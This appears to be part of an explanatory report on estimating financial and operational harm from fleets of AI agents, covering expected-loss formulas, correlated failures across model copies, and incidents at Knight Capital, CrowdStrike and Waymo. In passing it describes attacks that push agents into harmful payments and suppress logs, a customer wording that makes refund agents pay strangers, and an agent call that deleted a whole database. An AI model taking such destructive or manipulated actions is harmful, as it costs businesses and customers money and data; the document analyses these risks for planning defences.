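Nagaraj and Lee start from a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability that the borrower defaults, times the fraction of the exposure it would then lose, times the amount exposed. They replace these with three factors for one session of an agent's work:

Expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

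Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody recovers, and blast radius is reach.

Applying the identity to a single payment by a refund agent and scaling up gives the same answer as the fleet calculation. The probability is 1 percent, the severity is $60 (the unrecovered 15 percent of $400) and the payment reaches one account, so the expected harm is 60 cents. The fleet makes 150,000 payments in half an hour, which brings the expected harm to $90,000. A company that knows the expected harm of one action or session can therefore multiply it by the number that take place before the fleet stops.

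Reach plays a different part in the two calculations. The identity multiplies by reach, which suits an action like the one at PocketOS, where one call deleted a whole database and would have done more harm if the volume had held more data. A refund affects one account at a time, so reach only limits how many wrong payments the fleet can make. The choice of calculation therefore depends on the action, and estimating harm for a fleet whose login opens both the payment system and the customer database requires both.

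The identity gives an average. An average of $90,000 could mean losing about that much in every incident, or losing nothing in most and far more in a few. Correlation between the agents does not by itself change the average, but it changes how far a bad incident can exceed it.

### Twice the steps, slightly less than twice the risk

A session usually has several steps at which an agent could do harm. Nagaraj and Lee compute the probability of harmful action for the whole session from the chance *h* of harm at any one step. The chance that one step goes well is 1 − *h*. If the steps are independent, the chance that all *T* of them go well is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>, and the chance of at least one harmful action is

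1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

With *h* = 0.004, the chance is 4.7 percent over 12 steps and 9.2 percent over 24, which is just under double. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore mistaken when they remark that doubling the number of steps raises the chance "super-linearly at small h", meaning that it more than doubles.

The reason is that some sessions go wrong in both halves, and a count of sessions with at least one harmful action includes them only once. If *p* is the chance of at least one harmful action in the first 12 steps, the chance over 24 steps is 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>, which never exceeds 2*p*. When *h* is small, *p*<sup>2</sup> is tiny compared with 2*p*, so the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. When *h* is large, the risk levels off. At *h* = 0.18, it is 91 percent after 12 steps and 99 percent after 24. Nagaraj and Lee are still right about the broader point that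 letting an agent take more steps before anyone reviews its work increases the risk.

The formula helps decide how long one agent may work without review. It is nearly useless for a large fleet, because at 5,000 payments a minute with 1 percent of them wrong, at least one wrong payment is almost certain within ten seconds. The retailer then needs the expected number of harmful actions, *h* × *T*, which grows as long as the agents keep working.

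### Whether the risk per step stays the same

The compounding formula uses one value of *h* throughout a session. Toby Ord made a similar assumption about agents' failure at tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a task twice as long. Ord did not claim that the rate was precisely constant, and in 2026 he concluded that it probably declines as a task goes on.

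Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data behind this conclusion can't support it. The usual evidence is a curve of success rates for tasks of different lengths. If the failure rate is constant within each task but higher in hard tasks than in easy ones, a growing share of the agent's successes at longer lengths comes from easy tasks. The combined failure rate then appears to fall even though it hasn't fallen in any task. Zhao proposes running each task repeatedly and measuring how often two runs both succeed, and applies this method to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results reject a failure rate that is constant or falling on average. But they depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer release the result changes with how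 METR obtained the human completion times.

In other experiments, too, the rate wasn't constant, though it didn't always change in the same direction. In long runs studied in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. If steps failed independently at a constant rate, it would have completed about 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2 percent. The paper suggests that this happens because an agent tends to stick with a wrong hypothesis once it forms one. But the average across the paper's ten models fell from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while the same calculation predicts a fall to about 34 percent. The explanation may be right for Qwen3, but the results don't show that agents in general do worse than a constant rate predicts.

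Wang and colleagues studied how such errors persist in 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains no successful ones. A refund agent that wrongly concludes early on that an order hasn't been refunded may therefore repeat the error at each later step, even if the bank confirms the refund in between.

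All five of these studies concern mistakes or unfinished tasks, which are often harmless, so their rates can't replace a measured *h*. In a session of fixed length, how *h* varies from step to step makes little difference if its average stays the same. If *h* is 0.002 for the first six steps and 0.006 for the next six, the chance of at least one harmful action is 4.7 percent, the same as with 0.004 throughout. But if a company tests agents on 12 steps and then lets them take 50, its estimate can be too low, because the later steps may be riskier than any it has measured.

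### When one event makes every factor worse

Multiplying averages gives the right average only if the factors vary independently, and in a serious incident they often don't. Banks speak of *wrong-way risk* when the amount a client owes grows just as the client becomes less able to pay. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an attack on an agent similarly worsens all three factors in their identity together, by inducing harmful actions, suppressing the logs that would help with recovery, and gaining access to more systems.

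The simulation covers 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3 percent of them. In an attacked session, the chance of financial harm per step rises from 0.004 to 0.18, which makes at least one harmful action in the session about 19 times as likely. The share recovered falls from 85 to 25 percent, so the unrecovered share is five times as large, and reach becomes 2.5 times as large. By the identity, these changes together multiply the expected harm by roughly 240. The simulation also includes rare, large transfers that nobody can reverse, and these become more common under attack.

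Multiplying the averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 a session, but the true average in the simulation is $1,775, more than twice as much. One session in a hundred loses more than $16,764, and one in a thousand loses more than $373,084. Attacked sessions make up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. Nagaraj and Lee state that their parameters are illustrative and do not come from a real deployment, so the dollar amounts and the factor of two should not be applied to one. Multiplying averages will still underestimate the loss when two factors tend to rise together, because the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is then positive.

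The error share and the exposure time can rise together without an attacker. Suppose that nine in ten incidents at the retailer follow the original example, with 1 percent of payments wrong for 30 minutes. In the tenth, the website goes down and an automatic email tells every customer to submit again. This raises the share of wrong payments to 10 percent, and because the staff are busy with the website, the fleet runs for two hours. That incident costs $24 million. An estimate based on the average error share (1.9 percent) and the average exposure time (39 minutes) comes to about $1.5 million per incident, about half the true average of $2.94 million.

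The factors can also move in opposite directions. If half of all payments go wrong, the dashboard will look alarming and someone may stop the fleet within two minutes, after a loss of $2 million. If only 0.1 percent go wrong, the problem may go unnoticed for a day and cost $2.88 million. A low error share doesn't guarantee a small loss, so the retailer should ask how long each kind of failure would take to show up. If incidents with larger error shares were always caught sooner, multiplying averages would overstate the loss.

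It is safer to estimate the harm from each plausible event separately, using its own error share, exposure time, reach and recovery, and only then weight the results by how likely the events are. For the retailer, these events might be scattered duplicate requests, a website outage, and a customer who has found a wording that makes the agents pay strangers. The retailer should keep the separate results as well as the average. In the example with the outage, the average is $2.94 million, but nine out of ten incidents cost $600,000 each and the other costs $24 million. A retailer that sets aside $3 million for each incident will have far too little for the $24 million one and more than it needs for the rest.

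## Estimating how many agents will fail together

The average number of failures in a fleet does not depend on whether the agents fail together. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given hour, an average of ten fail per hour, whether the failures come one at a time or all at once. *Correlation*, the degree to which one agent's failure makes another's more likely at the same time, affects how far the number of failures in a bad hour can rise above that average.

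In the retry loop described earlier, a timeout leads an agent to keep repeating a payment until a person stops it. If each of the 1,000 refund agents has a 1 percent chance per hour of getting stuck this way (an illustrative number, like all those for this fleet), an average of ten get stuck each hour. When timeouts affect agents independently, the number is between 3 and 20 in nearly every hour. The average is the same if the only cause is a breakdown of the payment tool, but then all 1,000 agents get stuck in one hour out of 100 and none do in the other 99.

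For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, where the failures of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*]

Each agent contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) and has a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) with each of the *n* − 1 others. These covariances give the second term in the brackets. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical hour is from the average.

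| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that a second agent fails if one has failed | Average failures per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 percent | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 percent | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 100 percent | 10 | 99.5 |

In a fleet of 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.001 between any two agents' failures doubles the variance in how many fail, because the agents form almost half a million pairs. This correlation is hard to detect by testing two agents side by side. If each agent fails 1 percent of the time, its chance of failing when the other fails is about 1.1 percent, and it would take a very large number of trials to distinguish the two rates.

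A strongly correlated fleet also looks better most of the time. At a correlation of 1, 99 hours out of 100 pass without a failure, while the uncorrelated fleet almost never goes an hour without one. A manager who compared the two over a week in which the correlated fleet had no failures would probably choose it, even though all its agents can fail at once.

### When the spread matters

If every failure costs the same and the retailer can absorb any total loss, its long-run cost depends only on the average number of failures. The spread matters when a resource can run out or when losses grow faster than the number of failures.

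Suppose the retailer's staff can clear 50 stuck agents an hour. With no correlation, the number stuck almost never exceeds that, so the staff clear them all. With a correlation of 1, the staff have nothing to do for 99 hours and then face 1,000 stuck agents, 950 of which go on paying. The average number of failures is still ten an hour, but the average number left uncleared over the 100 hours rises from almost zero to 9.5 an hour. Losses can also accelerate if the wrong payments empty the account and valid refunds begin to bounce.

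### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that it can survive the loss of one, but a flood or a badly written maintenance procedure can disable both. This is a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several units from one shared cause. The *beta-factor model* assigns a fraction *β* of each unit's failures to causes that disable all the units together, and treats the remaining failures as independent. For two units that each fail with probability *p*,

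P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]<sup>2</sup>

If *p* is 1 percent and *β* is 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is about 0.108 percent. That is almost 11 times the 0.01 percent chance for independent pumps, even though only a tenth of failures have a common cause. Adding a third pump lowers the chance of losing all of them only to about 0.1 percent, whereas with independent pumps it would cut that chance by a factor of 100.

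When failures are this rare, *β* is almost equal to *ρ*. In the refund fleet, a *β* of 0.1 means about nine stuck agents in an ordinary hour and all 1,000 in one hour out of 1,000. But other failure patterns can have the same correlation. A slow payment tool might raise every agent's risk to 10.9 percent in one hour out of 11, with no failures in the other hours. The average is still ten stuck agents an hour and the correlation is still 0.1, but the fleet hardly ever has more than 150 agents stuck at once.

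| Pattern (illustrative) | Correlation | Hours with more than 50 stuck agents | Stuck agents in such an hour | Average uncleared per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate timeouts | 0 | Practically none | – | 0 |
| Separate timeouts and rare total breakdowns | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Occasional slowness that affects all agents | 0.1 | 1 in 11 | About 109 | 5.4 |
| Total breakdowns only | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9.5 |

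The two patterns with a correlation of 0.1 require different preparations. Hiring more staff would solve the occasional slowness, but no realistic number of staff can clear 1,000 agents by hand in an hour, so the rare breakdowns require a way to stop the whole fleet. To plan, the retailer therefore needs to know how many agents one cause can affect, as well as the correlation. The plain beta-factor model assumes that one cause affects them all, but later versions allow a cause to disable only some units.

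### Why a larger fleet does not average the risk away

A simulation by Nagaraj and Lee shows how sharing a model limits the benefit of adding agents to a fleet. They calculated the reserve each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses in all but the worst 1 percent of outcomes. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents that fail independently, good results offset bad ones, and the reserve falls to $153 per agent. It would keep falling toward the average loss of $59 as the fleet grew. If the 256 agents share a model, the reserve levels off at $782 per agent. The whole fleet then needs roughly $200,000, compared with $39,000 if the agents fail independently. As in their other simulations, the parameters are illustrative.

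The agents in the simulation fail together because they share a random number, the *common factor*. Each session gets a score that combines the common factor with a random number of its own, and an attack reaches the session if the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that attacks reach 3 percent of sessions on average, and the common factor accounts for 55 percent of the variation in scores. The median value of the common factor exposes about 0.25 percent of sessions, or fewer than one of the 256 agents. A value so bad that only 1 in 100 is worse exposes about 41 percent, or more than 100 agents. Banks model loan defaults in the same way, with the state of the economy as the common factor.

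Pooling risks across such a fleet cuts the reserve each agent needs to $782, about a third of the $2,245 a lone agent needs. If the agents failed in perfect unison, each would still need the full $2,245. This is a substantial benefit, although Nagaraj and Lee write that the fleet gets essentially none. Their simulation does support the narrower claim that pooling stops helping long before the reserve falls to the average loss.

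They also prove a general result. Suppose each agent's loss in a period consists of a loss of its own, which averages *μ*, and a common shock of size *M*, which strikes with probability *p*<sub>shock</sub>. Their measure of risk is *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst fraction *α* of periods. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* × *p*<sub>shock</sub> / *α* + *μ*

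The agents' own losses average out to *μ*, but the shock hits every agent or none, so averaging over more agents does not shrink it. In the paper's example, the shock hits in 3 percent of periods and *α* is 5 percent, so three-fifths of the worst periods contain a shock. With *M* = 1 and *μ* = 0.15, the expected shortfall approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 as the number of agents grows, while the average loss is 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752.

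The proof assumes that the agents' own losses are independent of each other and of the shock. It also assumes that the shock has a fixed size, is no more frequent than *α*, and hits the agents at full force on average. A company can influence only the last of these. If only 40 percent of the fleet depends on the faulty element, the shock's contribution to the floor falls to 40 percent of its full size.

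The theorem assumes that a shock occurs and shows that adding agents cannot dilute it. It doesn't show whether a shared model produces such shocks, how often, or how large they are, so these have to be measured.

### Measurements of shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed,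 though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These percentages cannot be used as *ρ* in the variance formula, because *ρ* depends on how often two agents fail on the same occasion, and this comparison covers only questions that both got wrong. The random baseline is also easy to exceed, because almost anyone would find some wrong answers plausible. The result is more relevant to a retailer that wants a second model to review refunds. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

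Their simulated job market comes closer to measuring simultaneous decisions. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When language models did the ranking, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure measures how much the models agree rather than how often they are wrong.

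*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* cites a figure that looks more directly useful, although it does not concern language models. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, by McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), two agents erred together 3.53 times as often as independent agents would have. These two agents classified records of network traffic using older statistical methods, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour comparison, and a third agent decided which cases to send to a person. On 82,332 records, the two classifiers were wrong 19.3 and 19.7 percent of the time. They were both wrong on 13.4 percent of the records, compared with the 3.8 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

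On a second dataset, of hospital readmissions, the ratio was only 1.30. The ratios exaggerate the difference between the datasets, because one classifier was wrong about half the time on the hospital data, and at that error rate the ratio cannot reach 2. The correlations, which are easier to compare, were 0.61 for the network traffic and 0.28 for the hospital records. On the network traffic, 57 percent of the system's errors occurred when the two classifiers agreed, so a rule that calls in a person when they disagree would have missed most of the errors.

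*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports the test most like the refund fleet. Pairs of language-model agents worked through 18,000 retail and financial tasks, some of which required them to apply refund rules, and ordinary code scored the results. The second agent in each pair received the first one's output. In the 6,000 tasks where both agents ran on Mistral Small 24B, they failed on 39.4 and 37.2 percent. Independent agents with those failure rates would have failed together on 14.6 percent of the tasks, but these two did so on 36.3 percent. Both failed in nine out of ten tasks where at least one did. The correlation between their failures, the *ρ* in the variance formula, was 0.92.

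A bad handoff makes the second agent's job harder, which could explain part of this. But in another arrangement, where the agents never saw each other's work, two copies of the model still both failed on 83 to 85 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. A stronger reason for caution is that Mistral Small is a weak model by 2026 standards and failed far more often than a retailer would tolerate, so agents that rarely fail may share a smaller or larger proportion of their failures.

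### Copies with different inputs do not all fail

Both agents in that experiment worked on the same task, but each refund agent deals with a different customer, so a correlation of 0.92 does not mean that the whole fleet fails whenever one agent does. A confusing message that makes one agent fail would probably make every other copy fail too, but the other copies are reading different messages.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also tested whether an agent's failure on one task predicted failure on the next. Across 19 series of results, the strongest correlation was about 0.05. Copies working on unrelated tasks should behave much like a single agent working on one task after another, so their failures should be nearly uncorrelated too.

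Even a small correlation between agents' failures matters in a large fleet. If every pair among 1,000 agents had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be 22, compared with 3.1 if failures were independent. The experiment also drew its tasks independently, so it could not include a day when every customer asks for the same refund twice.

Much of the correlation between copies therefore comes from what they are given to work on. Suppose that all the agents have the same chance of failing, *P*, in any one hour, that *P* varies from hour to hour, and that the agents otherwise fail independently. Then

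*ρ* = Var(*P*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the average of *P*. While unrelated requests arrive at a steady rate, *P* hardly varies and the correlation is close to zero, even though every agent has the same flaw. When an automatic email tells all customers to submit their requests again, *P* jumps for the whole fleet. The agents can go for months without any sign of correlation and then fail together, although nobody has changed them.

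Little is known about how often such hours occur in practice. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found only limited evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems. The experiments give good reason to expect correlated failures when many copies meet the same difficulty, but they don't provide a value of *ρ* that a company can apply to its own fleet.

### Whether mixing models helps

Running part of the fleet on a different model helps against a fault confined to one model. Suppose a fault disables every agent on one model in one hour out of 100. If half the refund agents run on a second model, with an equally frequent but unrelated fault, the chance of losing all 1,000 in the same hour falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The average number of agents down in an hour stays at ten, because the retailer loses 500 agents about twice as often as it would have lost 1,000. The standard deviation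 falls from 99.5 to about 70.

This calculation assumes that the two faults are unrelated, which is doubtful for the accurate models a retailer would want. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Coming from the same company was associated with still more agreement on wrong answers, about 7 percentage points more on the larger leaderboard and about 2 on the smaller one, so buying from two companies has some value.

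*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested the remedy directly by replacing the second agent's model while the first stayed on Mistral Small.

| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Share of tasks failed by either agent that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2 percent | 36.3 percent | 90.0 percent |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 50.8 percent | 38.2 percent | 73.6 percent |
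| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 36.9 percent | 33.1 percent | 79.4 percent |

With either replacement, the agents' failures were less strongly associated. But the retailer cares about how often both agents fail, and that changed little. With Gemma, joint failures fell by about 9 percent. With Ministral they rose, because its much higher failure rate outweighed the weaker association. The paper also tested the prediction that a model from another company would reduce the association more than a different model from the same company. The results did not consistently support this, and the paper reports the prediction as failed.

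A company also can't judge a mixture of models by how different their methods look. McDonnell and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which separates classes by fitting a boundary between them. The correlation with the random forest fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on the network traffic, but rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on the hospital records. To find out whether two models complement each other, a company has to run both on the tasks they will actually do and count the joint failures.

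Mixing models does not fix gaps outside the model. Every model in the refund fleet would read instructions that lack the duplicate check and could use the login to pay a stranger. At PocketOS, the token would have let any model delete the database. In the retailer's inventory, adding a second model changes only the model row, and all 1,000 agents still share the other seven elements.

Nagaraj and Lee add a theoretical case in which agents that share no model, instructions or tools still fail together. They assume that agents follow each other's behaviour more closely when conditions are bad. In their example, an agent passes on 10 percent of its peers' average loss in calm periods and 60 percent in stressed ones. The expected shortfall per agent then levels off at 0.29, compared with an average loss of 0.17. They call the assumption a conjecture because no experiment has tested whether AI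 agents defer to each other more under stress. The assumption would not apply to refund agents that never see each other's work.

### Estimating correlation from a fleet's own records

A company that already runs a fleet can estimate *ρ* by counting failures each hour and calculating the variance *V* of the counts. Rearranging the variance formula gives

*ρ* = [*V* / (*np*(1 − *p*)) − 1] / (*n* − 1)

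If the refund fleet averages ten failures an hour with a variance of 100, *ρ* is about 0.009. Even with *ρ* this small, the standard deviation is 10, about three times what it would be if the agents failed independently.

The estimate will miss any shared failure that has not happened yet. If the whole fleet fails once in 1,000 hours on average, a 30-day record has almost an even chance of containing no such failure. A retailer whose record contained none would conclude that its agents fail independently.

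Collecting more data does not help if the company fits the wrong model to it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* constructs two cases with three agents that each succeed 60 percent of the time. Each pair of agents succeeds together equally often in both cases, yet all three succeed together 39.2 percent of the time in the first and 33.0 percent in the second. The paper then fits a common-factor model, of the kind that Nagaraj and Lee use, to simulated data from the second case. The model gives a lower bound on the joint success rate that should hold 95 percent of the time. It held in 36 percent of trials with 250 observations each and in 1 percent of trials with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number.

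The paper's alternative is to calculate the lowest joint success rate compatible with the measurements, without assuming any pattern of dependence. For four agents, data on single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of only 24.6 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised the bound to 41.2 percent, still well below the observed 53.3 percent. This method is safe but laborious, and nobody can measure every group of three in a fleet of 1,000.

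For a fleet of that size, it is more practical to go through the inventory and estimate how often each shared element might fail or meet its trigger, and how many agents would then fail. Suppose the payment tool breaks down for everyone once in 1,000 hours, and once in 500 hours the old holiday rules cause the 80 agents that still use them to fail. Together with nine separate timeouts an hour, these causes produce just over ten failures an hour on average. The retailer can plan for that average, but it also has to be able to stop all 1,000 agents, because a payment tool breakdown would affect every one of them at the same time.

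## Comparing the estimates with recorded failures

The retailer's estimates so far use invented numbers, such as an exposure time of 30 minutes and a fixed loss of $400 on each wrong payment. Records of real failures offer a check on such assumptions. The best-documented failures involve trading software, security software and driverless cars rather than agents that issue refunds, but they are still useful because a company can measure speed, exposure time and recovery in much the same way for any fleet.

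### Knight Capital: one server missed out of eight

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, over about 45 minutes, the software that sent its orders to exchanges made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

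The router takes a customer's order and sends it to the exchanges in smaller pieces. Power Peg, an old function for doing this, used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it wasn't switched on for the next seven years.

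In 2012 the engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July they installed the new code on a few servers a day, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. When the programme opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

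The gap was therefore seven years old when a routine update triggered the failure. No problem appeared while the code was being installed over several days, presumably because orders with the flag did not arrive until the programme opened.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging about 89,000 trades and $10 million in losses a minute. An advance estimate of the harm that counted each customer order as one possible error would have been too low by a factor of nearly 19,000. Most of the damage came from repetition, as with the refund agent that keeps retrying a payment, and it began on a single machine.

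The loss averaged about $115 a trade but probably varied from trade to trade. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. A firm that buys heavily drives up the price it pays for the next share, so the later trades may well have cost more than the earlier ones. The formula for the refund fleet uses a fixed loss per action, so it would not include any such increase.

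Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The final loss was about 7 percent of those combined positions. As with the refunds, the firm had to be able to cover the full amount before it could recover most of it, and the SEC records that Knight had significant capital problems.

#### Why Knight's staff did not stop it sooner

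Knight had a warning before the first bad trade. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them. If staff had acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, the exposure time could have been zero.

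Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember a limit to notice that the firm had passed it. The tool also fell behind when volume was high and then gave wrong figures. A retailer whose dashboard shows only totals is likely to have similar trouble.

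The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, so a limit that blocked orders would have ended the incident almost at once. Even if staff had reacted twice as fast, the firm would still have lost about $230 million.

Instead, the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software failures. For the estimate, this means the number of failing units rose from one to eight during the incident. The SEC does not give a time for this step, so the share of the loss it caused is unknown. Knight had no guidance for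 its staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight had inventoried its controls the year before to comply with a market access rule. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The retailer's table of shared elements left out the duplicate check for the same reason.

Knight had already had a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market opened on Monday. The firm fixed that fault but did not check which other systems could send erroneous orders.

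### CrowdStrike: quick to withdraw, slow to repair

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Over the 78 minutes, that averages about 109,000 machines a minute.

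The machines all ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor and received the file through the same channel. The sensor used the file to recognise a certain kind of attack. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release had a bug that let the bad data through. When the sensor loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had reason to be confident because it had stress-tested this type of content in March, and four earlier releases of the same type had worked as expected. But those releases contained different data, so they were weak evidence that the new file would work. The machines that received the file all ran the same code on the same input, so they failed in the same way, unlike refund agents, which deal with different customers.

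New versions of the sensor went out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own machines and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files went out separately, so a customer who held back the newest sensor still received the file with everyone else, provided the older version was 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike promised staged delivery for these files only after the crash. A retailer has much the same arrangement if it tests every new model for weeks but lets a contractor edit the agents' instructions in an afternoon. The inventory therefore needs a separate row for each route by which a change can reach the fleet.

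Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them manually and sent hundreds of engineers and experts to work with customers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the company's Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July, US Pacific time, and about 99 percent by 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. These percentages cover all the company's Windows sensors, compared with the week before, so they do not show how many of the 8.5 million crashed machines were still down on either date. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the second figure is close to normal.

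The refund formula does not fit this kind of harm well. A duplicate refund loses money only when it is issued, so stopping the fleet stops the loss. A crashed computer keeps costing its owner money until somebody repairs it, and the total depends on how many machines crash, how long each one is down and how much an hour of downtime costs. A faster withdrawal would have reduced only the number of machines.

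The refund agents could cause harm of this kind too. Suppose that in half an hour they wrongly closed 1,500 customer accounts instead of paying 1,500 duplicates (the numbers are again illustrative). If a clerk needs ten minutes to check and reopen an account, the repair takes 250 hours. Ten clerks would need just over three working days, during which some of those customers could not order anything.

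### San Francisco: cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more.

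A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone answers. That usually happens promptly. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to clear its cars from the streets. (It had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m., because its own facilities had lost power.)

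Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, over 96 percent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The authority also counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually.

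The cause was the combination of a rule that every car followed and a remote service that they all relied on. A slow answer from the remote workers would not have held up cars that proceeded on their own judgement, and with enough remote workers the rule would have delayed each car by only a few seconds. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up these confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

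A fairly modest rise in demand can overwhelm such a service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 25, the queue grows by five every minute. After 55 minutes it contains 275 requests, and the newest will wait almost 14 minutes. A two-thirds rise in demand has taken the wait from practically nothing to long enough to block a street. An estimate that assumed a constant harm per car would not account for this, because each additional car also lengthens the wait for the others.

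*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account of the harm. It identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. The agency believes many more incidents went unreported because its staff were dealing with the emergency, and it concedes that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

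Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The cars and the people trying to get them moved all needed Waymo's staff at the same time. A company that plans to stop its fleet by telephoning a supplier should find out how many other customers would be calling during the same failure.

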